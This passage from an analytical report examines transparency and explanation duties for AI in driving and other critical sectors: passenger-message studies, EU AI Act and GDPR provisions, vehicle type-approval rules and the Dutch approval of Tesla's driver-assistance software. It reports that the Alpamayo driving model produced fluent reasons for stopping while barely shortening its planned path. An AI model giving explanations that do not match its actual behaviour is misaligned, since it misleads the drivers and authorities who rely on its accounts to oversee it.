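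Silence reduced usefulness, from 4.71 to 2.39 for the pedestrian. Delayed messages were about as useful as immediate ones, and passengers found the delay more appropriate. One participant explained that hearing about an event "confirms that the car noticed the event too". This participant wanted evidence of what the car had perceived rather than news about the road, and a message provides that evidence only if it depends on what the software has detected.

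Passengers' pupils also widened more when the voice stayed silent about events on the road. Wider pupils can indicate mental effort, so silence may not be restful for someone watching whether the car will stop. They can also indicate alertness, which would be useful in a driver who has to supervise the car.

Small differences in the ratings should be treated with caution. Passengers found the message about the emergency vehicle slightly more intrusive under the selective approach (2.46 against 1.90), even though it was identical under both, perhaps because they had become used to quiet. In most other cases, the interruption ratings fell by about three times this difference or more, so it does not account for those falls.

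The more people trusted automated vehicles before the experiment, the more appropriate they found the selective approach (a correlation of 0.79). A manufacturer that chose one setting for everyone would therefore probably disappoint the wary passengers who most want reassurance.

Hamid and colleagues did not test messages given before the car acts. Such messages could help a passenger brace for a planned stop or a driver prepare to take over, but there is no time for them in an emergency. The brake in the earlier example acts with less than one second left, which is barely enough time to say "pedestrian ahead" and too little for anyone to respond.

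### Reassuring explanations

Good communication should make people trust a system more when it is reliable and less when it is not. To test this, researchers have to vary both the communication and the quality of the driving. Kaufman and colleagues varied only the explanations. Colley and colleagues varied the display, but their car always gave way correctly, and Hamid and colleagues varied when a voice spoke during a safe ride. These experiments can show that trust rises or falls, but not whether it matches the car's reliability.

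Research outside driving suggests that explanations could lead drivers to rely on a system too much. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and relied on the AI too much. When the AI was wrong, they did best under the conditions they liked and trusted least. The paper recommends making users stop and ask why a recommendation might be wrong. A doctor reading a scan has time to do this, but a driver in the last second before a collision does not. Drivers could instead do it while learning to use the system, by working through examples of its failures.

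For a driver who supervises the car, a reassuring explanation can be worse than none. In tests by Cercola and colleagues, Alpamayo could generate text saying that the car should stop, yet hardly shorten its planned path. If a car displayed such a reason on its screen, the driver would understand it at once and see that it matched the road ahead. She might then not brake because the car seemed to have the situation under control, when she might have braked if the screen had been blank.

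That display could score very well in the survey of users' understanding that ALTAI recommends. It would be more useful to test drivers in a simulator where the car fails after some of its explanations, and compare how many brake in time with and without the display.

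## Transparency duties under the AI Act and data protection law

The guidelines do not oblige a carmaker to run such a test or take any other step. Binding duties come mainly from two EU laws. The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and regulates AI systems according to their risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018, so some people already had a right to information about automated decisions before the expert group first met. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* contrasts the AI Act with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that most regulators have issued.

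Most of the AI Act's transparency duties concern high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes sorting job applications, scoring credit, and keeping road traffic and power supplies safe. It can also be high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside check under the laws in Annex I. Cars belong to a part of Annex I with separate rules, so the articles described here do not apply directly to the emergency brake.

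The duties fall on the provider, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of these duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### The guidelines in the recitals and the articles

EU laws begin with recitals, numbered paragraphs that give the reasons for the law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but recitals create no duties of their own. Recital 27 of the AI Act cites the 2019 guidelines and lists their seven requirements, which it describes as non-binding principles. It recommends the guidelines as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct and encourages standards bodies to take them into account.

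The recital also changes who should learn what. Under the guidelines, end users should hear about a system's capabilities and limitations. In the recital, this information goes to deployers, while the people affected are to be informed about their rights. The articles divide the information in much the same way:

| Clause in the guidelines | Binding counterpart | Who owes it | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
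| Document data, training and design | AI Act, Article 11 | Provider | Authorities and certification bodies |
| Document the system's decisions | Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Provider and deployer | Mainly authorities |
| Explain the technical process | Article 13, in part | Provider | Deployer |
| Communicate capabilities and limits | Article 13 | Provider | Deployer |
| Enable human supervision | Articles 14 and 26 | Provider and deployer | The people who supervise the system |
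| Tell people that they are interacting with AI | Article 50 | Provider | The people who interact with it |
| Explain decisions to those affected | Article 86 | Deployer | Affected persons, for most listed uses |
| Document trade-offs | Annex IV | Provider | Authorities and certification bodies |
| Offer a human alternative | GDPR, Article 22, for some decisions | Whoever is responsible for the data | The person concerned |
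| Try the simplest model (pilot list only) | None | – | – |

Article 9 of the AI Act contains a weaker form of the rule that a system should not go ahead without an acceptable trade-off. It requires the provider to reduce a system's risks until the provider can judge the remaining risk acceptable. The provider still makes that judgement first, but an authority can now overrule it.

### Documentation and logs

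Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must write technical documentation that lets authorities assess whether the system complies with the law. Annex IV lists the contents, including the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin and labelling of the training data, and the test results. The provider must keep the documents for ten years. The guidelines specified neither the contents nor the period. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which certification bodies must accept.

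Article 12 requires systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and monitor the system in use. The article specifies which events to record only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. The provider of a system that controls gas pressure has to decide whether to log every reading or only the alarms. If it logs only alarms, the log will not show a pressure drop that the system missed.

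Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. If an injured person consults a lawyer in the seventh month, the operator may already have lawfully deleted the logs. Even if the logs still exist, neither article gives that person a right to see them or the documentation.

### Does Article 13 require explaining a model?

Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 13*. The provider must supply instructions covering the system's purpose, its accuracy, circumstances that may reduce that accuracy, and known or foreseeable risks.

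Some readers find in this article a duty to explain the model. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, written for engineers, links explainability techniques to several parts of the article. The wording gives this reading some support, because the instructions must describe any technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs, and Article 14 requires that the people supervising a system be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the available interpretation tools. The law's purpose also supports it. In its overview *AI Act*, the European Commission justifies the legislation partly by the fact that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision.

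Article 13 of the AI Act can be read as not requiring explainable AI. Only "where applicable" must the provider describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, or supply information for interpreting that output. A provider whose system has no such ability can argue that there is nothing to describe. *The Role of Explainable AI in the Context of the AI Act* (Panigutti et al., 2023) concluded that the draft law neither required explainable AI nor banned black-box systems, and relied instead on documentation and human oversight.

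The second reading fits the text better, because a person can interpret an output without knowing what caused it. Suppose software gives a loan applicant a score of 0.4. If the instructions state that 12 in 100 people with this score later defaulted, and that the figure is unreliable for people under 21, a bank employee can interpret the score and use it sensibly without knowing how the model reached it. But the first paragraph's duty to make outputs interpretable is not qualified by "where applicable". A provider that supplied the score without explaining what it meant would therefore break the law, however opaque its model.

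The permissive reading causes trouble when the applicant asks the bank for an explanation, which Article 86 may entitle her to. The provider must choose the degree of transparency with a view to the duties in Section 3 of the AI Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 86 is in a different chapter. A deployer such as the bank could therefore owe an explanation that the provider never clearly had to make possible. A careful bank would insist in the purchase contract on receiving the information needed for that explanation.

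Article 14 also requires that supervisors be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard its output, and stop it. Awareness of this tendency might have helped the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study, but it does not remove the tendency, and Article 14 contains no test of whether supervisors catch errors.

### Disclosing that a system is AI

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026 and covers systems whether or not they are high-risk. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video must mark the output in a form that computers can detect. According to the European Commission's summary, deployers must tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them,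 and must disclose deepfakes and some AI-written texts on matters of public interest.

Providers whose generative AI systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty. According to *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (Piñeiro, 2026), the Commission published guidelines on the whole article on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before it took effect.

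The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system is the part of the transparency requirement that became law most completely, and probably the least useful part in a critical sector. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, a bank customer must be told that she is chatting with software, but not how often it is wrong. Article 50 also does not require turquoise lamps on self-driving cars, because under Article 2, as amended, only a few provisions of the Act apply to high-risk systems in vehicles, and Article 50 is not among them.

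### The right to an explanation

Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person affected by a decision has her own right to an explanation under certain conditions. A deployer must have based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must also have legal effects on the person or affect her similarly significantly, in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

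The typical case is a rejected loan applicant, like the woman whose bank had counted a debt she had already repaid. The consumer organisation BEUC, whose representative criticised the guidelines, had campaigned for this right. It argues that the explanation must enable consumers to challenge the decision effectively (BEUC, 2026). Recital 171 supports that view by describing the explanation as a basis on which people can exercise their rights.

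The right to an explanation under Article 86 does not apply to the "systems listed under point 2" of Annex III, which covers critical infrastructure, so people lack this right in several sectors where an error can kill them. According to the law firm Steptoe, the exception covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

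If a city's AI system for traffic lights shows green in two directions and a van hits a cyclist, the cyclist cannot use Article 86. Removing the exception that excludes her might not help her much, because it is doubtful that the city took a decision about her when the lights changed automatically.

The exception matters more if, during a power shortage, an operator follows an AI system's recommendation on which districts to disconnect to keep the grid from collapsing, and a man who depends on a ventilator at home ends up in hospital. Without the exception, he would have a good claim to an explanation, because the deployer took a decision based on the system's output that seriously affected his health. The grid company might argue that the system only improves efficiency and is not a safety component. If that were right, the system would fall outside point 2, but probably also outside Annex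 III altogether, so he would still have no right under Article 86. The 2026 amendments make this argument harder to win, because any system whose failure would endanger health and safety now counts as a safety component.

Security is one possible reason for the exception, since detailed explanations could help someone attack a power grid. But it is not a strong reason for excluding everybody, because the article's second paragraph already allows EU or national law to restrict the right. Legislators could have protected sensitive details that way, without a general exception.

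Both victims can complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the AI Act. The consolidated articles reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* allow anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement to do so. Once the high-risk duties apply, the authority can examine the documentation and logs, and providers must report serious incidents to it, but the victims have no right to its findings. Their best chance of seeing evidence may be a claim for compensation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products, including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It allows a court to order a manufacturer to disclose evidence if the claimant has a plausible case, and to presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. These rules help people who can afford to sue, and only against whoever is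 liable for the product.

Even for loans and jobs, the right to an explanation is weaker than it appears. The AI Act's fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover do not apply to refusing an explanation, although member states can introduce their own penalties. The fines do apply to breaches of Article 13, through the provider's general duties, so deployers may take the duty to explain less seriously.

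It is also unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. It is outside the postponed sections, so it formally took effect on 2 August 2026, the date the Austrian Sozialministerium (2025) had given consumers before the amendment. But the rule that classifies a system as high-risk is inside those sections and does not apply until December 2027. Under the amended Article 111, if a high-risk system was already on the market before the new date, the AI Act generally applies to its operators only if the design changes significantly afterwards. On the most natural reading, an applicant rejected today by existing credit-scoring software has no claim under Article 86, and may not have one in 2028 either if the provider leaves the software as it is.

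### Dun & Bradstreet and the data protection route

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions that use their personal data. The EU Court of Justice explained what this phrase means in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, on 27 February 2025.

A mobile phone company refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract for about €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, had rated her as not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, and a court agreed that it had not done so adequately. When the City of Vienna declined to enforce that decision, CK went to a Vienna court, which referred the case to the Court of Justice of the EU. The Vienna court was troubled that the information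 CK had received indicated a particularly good credit standing, although she had been refused the contract because of the assessment.

The Court of Justice held that a person can require an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result, which would be a counterfactual explanation.

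The ruling goes further than the guidelines in two ways. A company must explain its decisions however complex its system is, whereas the guidelines allow substitutes for an explanation when the system is a black box. The explanation must also describe what the company actually did, so a plausible account is not enough, and faithfulness is in effect a legal requirement. The Court did not decide whether post-hoc methods such as SHAP can meet this requirement. A company with a true black box could still test how changing a person's income or debt affects their score, and report the result accurately.

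The Court held that a company cannot withhold an explanation simply by declaring its method a trade secret. The company must give the information it considers protected to the data protection authority or the competent court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. The Court found an Austrian provision incompatible with the GDPR because it denied access, in principle, whenever access would endanger a trade secret. Review by an authority or court deals well with secrecy, but it does not help when the company has no explanation to give.

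The two rights overlap but cover different people:

| | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of decision | Based solely on automated processing | Based on a system's output, even if a human decides |
| Systems covered | Any that process the person's data | High-risk systems in Annex III, except critical infrastructure |
| What the person learns | How the system used her data to reach the result | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
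| Maximum EU-wide fine | €20 million or 4 per cent of turnover | None specified for most deployers |

According to an opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it overlaps with the GDPR right. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and the Court has interpreted the GDPR broadly. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that a score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving it relies heavily on it. Article 86 is still needed where a human really decides with the help of a system, as in much recruitment. Neither right helps the cyclist, since the traffic lights did not use her personal data to decide anything about her.

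### The postponement and the missing standards

Regulation 2026/1744, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the duties by 16 months for the listed uses and by 12 months for regulated products. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). A footnote in the European Union's official text dates the Council's decision to 29 June. Parliament's research service gives 29 May as the adoption date, which cannot be right because Parliament had not yet voted. The regulation is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

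The legislators' main reason was that harmonised standards were late. European standards bodies write these technical specifications at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows one can presume that it complies with the part of the law the standard covers. The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026.

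By then, one standard, EN 18286, was ready. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as covering quality management systems, the internal procedures an organisation uses to ensure compliance. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It can help a provider organise the writing of instructions, but it does not specify how transparent a system must be for a deployer to interpret its output. The standards on transparency, logging and human oversight are still in development.

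The people writing these standards may therefore decide much of the dispute over Article 13. On 27 November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Outsiders have little chance of influencing what "sufficiently transparent" will mean in practice if they cannot find out who is proposing what.

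The argument for the delay is that without standards, each provider has to work out for itself how to prove that it complies. This costs small companies the most, and a provider that guesses wrong may have to redesign a finished product. Many member states had also been slow to set up the authorities and certification bodies that would check compliance. Parliament presented the postponement as a way to prevent legal uncertainty. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports that banks, whose credit-scoring systems are on the high-risk list, welcomed the delay.

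These are good reasons to postpone duties that depend on measurement, such as achieving an appropriate level of accuracy, but they are much weaker for transparency. Even without a standard, a provider can state what its system is for, how accurate it was in tests and where it is known to fail. The legislators could have left those parts of Article 13 in place and postponed the rest.

The delay also has a lasting effect because existing systems are exempt. If a provider lawfully sells one unit before the new date, it can go on selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could remain exempt for years. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed, but private employers and banks have no such deadline. Software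 that needs frequent redesign will lose the exemption sooner, so the exemption's effect depends on what authorities accept as a significant change.

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and only give Brussels more time. She is right that the main transparency articles for high-risk systems are almost unchanged. Article 13 will take effect with the same ambiguous wording it would have had in 2026.

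The Commission originally proposed to link the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support, with the present dates as the latest start. The legislators instead chose fixed dates, which companies can plan for. But if the standards bodies miss another deadline, providers will have to interpret Article 13 on their own in December 2027.

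## Transparency in the approval of vehicles

The unsettled meaning of Article 13 matters less to carmakers than to banks, because most of the AI Act, including that article, does not apply directly to vehicles. A carmaker needs type approval before it can sell a car, so the approval rules largely determine what it has to disclose about its AI and to whom.

### Article 2(2) and the vehicle laws

Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. An AI safety component in a Section A product, such as a lift or a medical device, has to meet the high-risk requirements as well as the product's own rules. Section B lists the laws on motor vehicles, tractors, trains, ships' equipment and aircraft. Under Article 2(2), only a few of the Act's provisions apply to high-risk systems in these products. The emergency brake probably counts as high-risk, since its purpose is to prevent injuries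 and an outside authority has to approve the car. But its manufacturer does not have to provide the documentation, logs or instructions that this classification normally requires.

Legislators made the exception because these sectors already had their own authorities and procedures, and they amended the sectors' laws instead. Article 107 of the AI Act adds a paragraph to Regulation 2018/858, the general law on type approval, and Article 109 adds one to Regulation 2019/2144, on vehicle safety. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 109*, the high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account" when the Commission adopts certain detailed rules on AI safety components.

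This duty binds the Commission, not carmakers, and only when it writes new rules. The Commission could consider a requirement and still leave it out. Even if it adopted all the requirements, including those on documentation and logging and those in Article 13, the rules would give an injured pedestrian no right to an explanation. Article 109 concerns only the rules for automated vehicles, so any change to the rules for the emergency brake, which only assists a driver, would have to come through Article 107.

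Regulation 2026/1744 did not change the wording of either article, but it brought both into effect on 27 July 2026, six days earlier than planned. It also added to the short list of provisions that apply to vehicles, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The main addition is *Article 60a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) on road tests, which lets member states allow manufacturers to test AI systems in real conditions to check whether they meet the high-risk requirements. A carmaker can test whether its system would comply with Article 13, although it has no duty to comply.

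The same regulation moved machinery from Section A to Section B, but it also required the Commission to add matching requirements to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Vehicles have no such deadline. According to a recital in the European Union's official text, the laws in Section B will incorporate the requirements "in due course", so legislators still regarded this as future work in July 2026. All the vehicle rules described below date from before the Commission's duty took effect.

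High-risk obligations will apply to Annex I products in general from 2 August 2028, but they will apply to vehicle safety components only once a vehicle rule adopts them. ERTICO, a public-private partnership for transport technology, told its members that the obligations would apply to these components from the 2028 date, which is hard to reconcile with Article 2(2).

### How a driverless shuttle gets approved

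Commission Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, adopted in August 2022, governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, which need no driver. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route, and cars that park themselves in designated car parks. It originally allowed approval only for small series, which for passenger cars means up to 1,500 of each type a year. The shuttle that stopped for a plastic sheet would need approval under this regulation.

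The manufacturer first submits documents describing the conditions in which the shuttle may drive, its sensors, and what it does when something fails. The manufacturer must also explain the outline of the software's architecture and show how it arrived at the system's logic. This wording comes from older rules for conventional electronics, where manufacturers could answer with a chain of design decisions. For a trained network, they can instead describe the data, the training and the tests, which provides traceability rather than an explanation. Some confidential analysis stays with the manufacturer, where the authority's inspectors can read it.

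The documents must also contain a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the shuttle is safe enough for its intended use. The manufacturer identifies hazards, such as missed pedestrians and needless stops, and shows how the design deals with each. The manufacturer also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The regulation gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours, as a guide.

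A manufacturer cannot demonstrate this figure by road testing alone. If deaths occur at random at a rate of r per hour, the chance of none in t hours is e⁻ʳᵗ. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 10⁻⁷, the manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death, because rt would then be 3 and e⁻³ is about 0.05. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles running ten hours a day would take about five and a half years to drive those hours. The safety case therefore has to rely on indirect evidence, such as simulations, hazard analysis and much shorter road tests.

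The authority then audits the manufacturer's safety management system, meaning its procedures for finding hazards, controlling software changes and learning from incidents. Such an audit might have exposed Uber's inadequate risk assessment before the Tempe crash, but it probably would not have exposed the gap in Cruise's design.

The authority also has the shuttle tested on a track and on public roads. The scenarios include a vehicle cutting in, a blocked lane and a person crossing. Simulations can supplement these tests if the manufacturer shows that their results match reality. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles, report serious occurrences to the authorities, and report once a year on whether the vehicles perform as well as it claimed. The stop for the plastic sheet would probably appear in these reports, because a passenger was hurt.

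Users get an operating manual, mainly intended for the shuttle's owner and the staff who run the service. Passengers must be able to stop the shuttle, but nobody has to tell the passenger with the injured wrist why the network mistook a plastic sheet for a person. The regulation requires more traceability than the guidelines but less explainability, and nearly everything the manufacturer discloses goes to an authority.

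### Lane keeping and driver assistance

Two UN regulations, which also apply in the EU, cover cars with someone in the driver's seat:

| | UN Regulation 157 | UN Regulation 171 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Automated lane keeping | Driver control assistance |
| In force since | January 2021 | September 2024 |
| Who is driving | The system, while it is on | The human, at all times |
| Where it works | Motorways and similar roads, first up to 60 km/h, since 2023 up to 130 km/h | Wherever the manufacturer designed it to work |
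| What the driver must learn from the car | Whether the system is on, and when to take over | Whether the system is on, and when to pay more attention |
| If the driver does not respond | The car brings itself to a stop | Warnings escalate, and the car finally stops |

Regulation 157 sets an unusually precise standard of behaviour. For cases where another vehicle cuts in, it describes a competent driver who takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. The system should avoid any collision that this driver would avoid. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the gap shrinks by about 19 metres before this driver starts braking, so the standard may not require the system to avoid hitting a car that cuts in 15 metres ahead.

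Anyone can read this standard, argue about it and check a car against it without knowing how the software works. But it only covers situations that somebody thought to describe. The regulation's test for pedestrians involves an unobstructed person crossing at no more than 5 km/h. A network that passes might still give a low score to a pedestrian half hidden by an umbrella.

Regulation 171 covers systems that depend on the driver, so it includes more requirements about communication. The car must monitor whether drivers are paying attention and warn them if they look away for more than a few seconds. The manufacturer must make information about the system's limits freely available and must not describe the system in a way that misleads customers about its capabilities. In Europe, this prohibition is part of the approval rules, whereas California's DMV had to rely on a state advertising law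 to achieve something similar.

Both regulations require documents, an audit and monitoring after approval, much as Regulation 2022/1426 does. Neither requires manufacturers to explain why a neural network produced a particular output.

### The UN regulation on automated driving systems

The general regulation for driverless vehicles that a UN forum adopted in June 2026 is not yet in force. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected it to take effect in about a month. But the United Nations (2026) treaty notification, dated 30 July, still calls it a draft and gives countries six months to object. It becomes binding unless more than one-fifth of the parties object. That many objections are unlikely, since more than half of the 62 parties took part in the June vote and all those voting were in favour, according to an AFP report carried by CTV News.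 An official told AFP that he expected the regulation to take effect in January 2027.

The forum adopted identical rules under a second treaty, whose members include the United States, Canada and China. Only the first treaty provides for mutual recognition, under which a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. Neither set of rules covers driver assistance.

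An automated driving system must be free from unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", in the words of the draft quoted by Connected Automated Driving. The manufacturer must present a safety case, undergo an audit of its safety management, show that its simulations are credible, and report on its vehicles in use. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict tests with pass marks, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The law firm Sidley likewise notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that there is no single performance figure to meet.

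This approach suits a technology that changes quickly, but it makes approval depend on the authority's judgement. Two competent authorities could read the same safety case and disagree. According to GlobalAutoRegs, guidance on what evidence to expect was still in draft for the working group's September session. Switzerland asked whether the regulation's requirements on an authority's competence also apply to authorities that receive another country's approval. The United Kingdom's representative answered that they apply only to the authority granting it. A country may therefore have to accept a driverless car based on a safety case that its own experts have not assessed.

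Mutual recognition could also limit what the Commission can do under Articles 107 and 109. If the Commission added a transparency requirement that the UN regulation lacks, carmakers with a UN approval from, for example, Japan would probably argue that the EU had already agreed to accept their vehicles. Such a requirement would have been easiest to include while countries were negotiating the UN text. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA nevertheless regards the rules as the start of a framework that will need refinement, not as "definitive validation" of the technology.

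### The Dutch approval of Tesla's software

On 10 April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), driver-assistance software built around a single large neural network. Electrek (2026) reports that the approval falls under UN Regulation 171. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must stay attentive and remain responsible.

The approval was at first valid only in the Netherlands. EU law provides for this when a technology is new and the existing rules do not fully fit it. The manufacturer must show through tests that the vehicle is at least as safe as those rules require. Other countries in the EU may recognise the approval for their own roads, and a committee of all 27 member states votes on whether to extend it to the whole EU.

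RDW says it examined and tested the system for more than a year and a half, on its own track and on public roads. The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla's FSD Supervised* (2026) adds that the evidence included 1.6 million kilometres of European driving and more than 400 requirements. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published after the responsible minister answered questions in parliament in June, states that the authority also collected its own data and continues to monitor the system. For its assessment, RDW used data from recent Tesla models without the software, which is a fairer comparison than the average car on the road.

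The 1.6 million kilometres are enough to reveal common faults but not to measure how often the system has serious crashes. Tesla reports one major collision per 8.2 million kilometres or so in the United States. Even a system five times as dangerous would have a 38 per cent chance of covering 1.6 million kilometres without one. RDW must therefore have relied heavily on its own tests, on less serious events, or on data from elsewhere.

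The public could read RDW's explanations, which describe the kinds of evidence it used. To check the comparison with other Teslas, an outsider would also need the distances, types of road, crashes and driver interventions for both groups. EU law requires an approval authority to share its test reports with its counterparts in other countries, but not with the public. Six days after the approval, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a non-profit organisation, sent RDW a letter, *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). Two weeks later, in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), ETSC complained that an unelected committee could extend the approval to all of Europe "behind closed doors".

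The public has since learned some details from other sources. NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026) reports that RDW denied having received misleading data. In October, a Reuters investigation found that the evidence for fewer crashes was weaker than Tesla claims, according to The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (2026). Internal emails show that Tesla pressured RDW during the examination, as Schröder (2026) describes in the German magazine *Drehmoment*. The emails are not evidence that RDW gave in, but without the test results, outsiders have little with which to counter the suspicion that it did.

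In November, RDW approved Tesla's request to reduce the maximum margin by which its software can exceed speed limits from 50 to 10 per cent (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). Where the limit is 50 km/h, this reduces the highest speed from 75 to 55 km/h and nearly halves the braking distance. The margin was a human decision, like the emergency brake's threshold of 0.8, and was unrelated to the opacity of the network. It can be explained to anyone in one sentence. The guidelines' clause on explaining human decisions would have been enough reason to ask why Tesla chose 50 per cent and why RDW accepted it.

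*Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) reports that Germany's transport minister supports rapid approval throughout the EU. By Prior's (2026) count in the *Foreign Policy Journal*, Italy's support in November brought the total to 12 of the 27 member states. Approval requires at least 15, which must also represent 65 per cent of the EU's population. The committee may vote on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), which adds that the system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving. The new name is much closer to what Regulation 171 expects of a manufacturer's descriptions.

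### Should approval require an explanation?

Fernández Llorca and Gómez, researchers at the Joint Research Centre, would make explainability a condition of type approval. The existing rules reflect the view that an authority should instead judge what a vehicle does and how carefully its maker works, whatever technology the vehicle uses. In *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, who leads research on safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, welcomed the UN regulation partly because it is technology-neutral. He did not argue against explanations, but a technology-neutral rule can hardly require them only of neural networks.

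People who think safe behaviour is enough can point to human drivers. An examiner grants a driving licence after watching a candidate drive, without asking how her brain recognises a pedestrian. They can also cite Waymo's low rate of crashes with serious injuries. They can fairly object that a duty to explain might produce worthless explanations, such as Alpamayo's fluent but unreliable reasons, which an authority might wrongly accept as proof of explainability.

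A passed driving test reveals less about how a network will handle the next situation than about how a person will. People recognise each other in much the same way, so a candidate who stops for one pedestrian will almost certainly stop for another who is carrying an umbrella, and an examiner can infer a great deal from a short drive. Also, Waymo's record comes from vehicles already on the road, and no manufacturer has such evidence when it first applies for approval, as the calculation of 30 million hours shows.

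This gap between tested and untested situations is the best argument for the Joint Research Centre's position. A track test would show only that a car failed to stop, whereas the method Cercola and colleagues used on Alpamayo can show whether the network missed the obstacle or detected it but did not stop the car. An authority could use such findings to choose its test scenarios, even if they are far from a full explanation.

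However, it is too early to make explainability a pass-or-fail condition, because researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure whether an explanation of a driving network is faithful. A more modest rule, workable now, would require manufacturers to include in the safety case whatever internal evidence they have about how the network fails, and authorities to publish a summary of the test results and main design choices, such as a margin over the speed limit. With such a summary, ETSC and others could have questioned the 50 per cent margin before the first Dutch drivers used it.

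## The requirement in aviation and medicine

As with cars, most of the AI Act does not apply directly to aircraft, but makers of medical devices will have to meet its high-risk requirements from August 2028. The two sectors also differ in who needs an explanation. A pilot is trained on the equipment and watches it work, whereas a patient depends on a doctor to judge the software's findings.

### From the assessment list to the cockpit

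The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and drafts the EU's technical rules for aviation. Its concept papers on AI describe the evidence it expects to ask companies for before it approves machine learning in aircraft, air traffic control or maintenance. The papers are not binding, but EASA says it already applies them to certification projects through special conditions.

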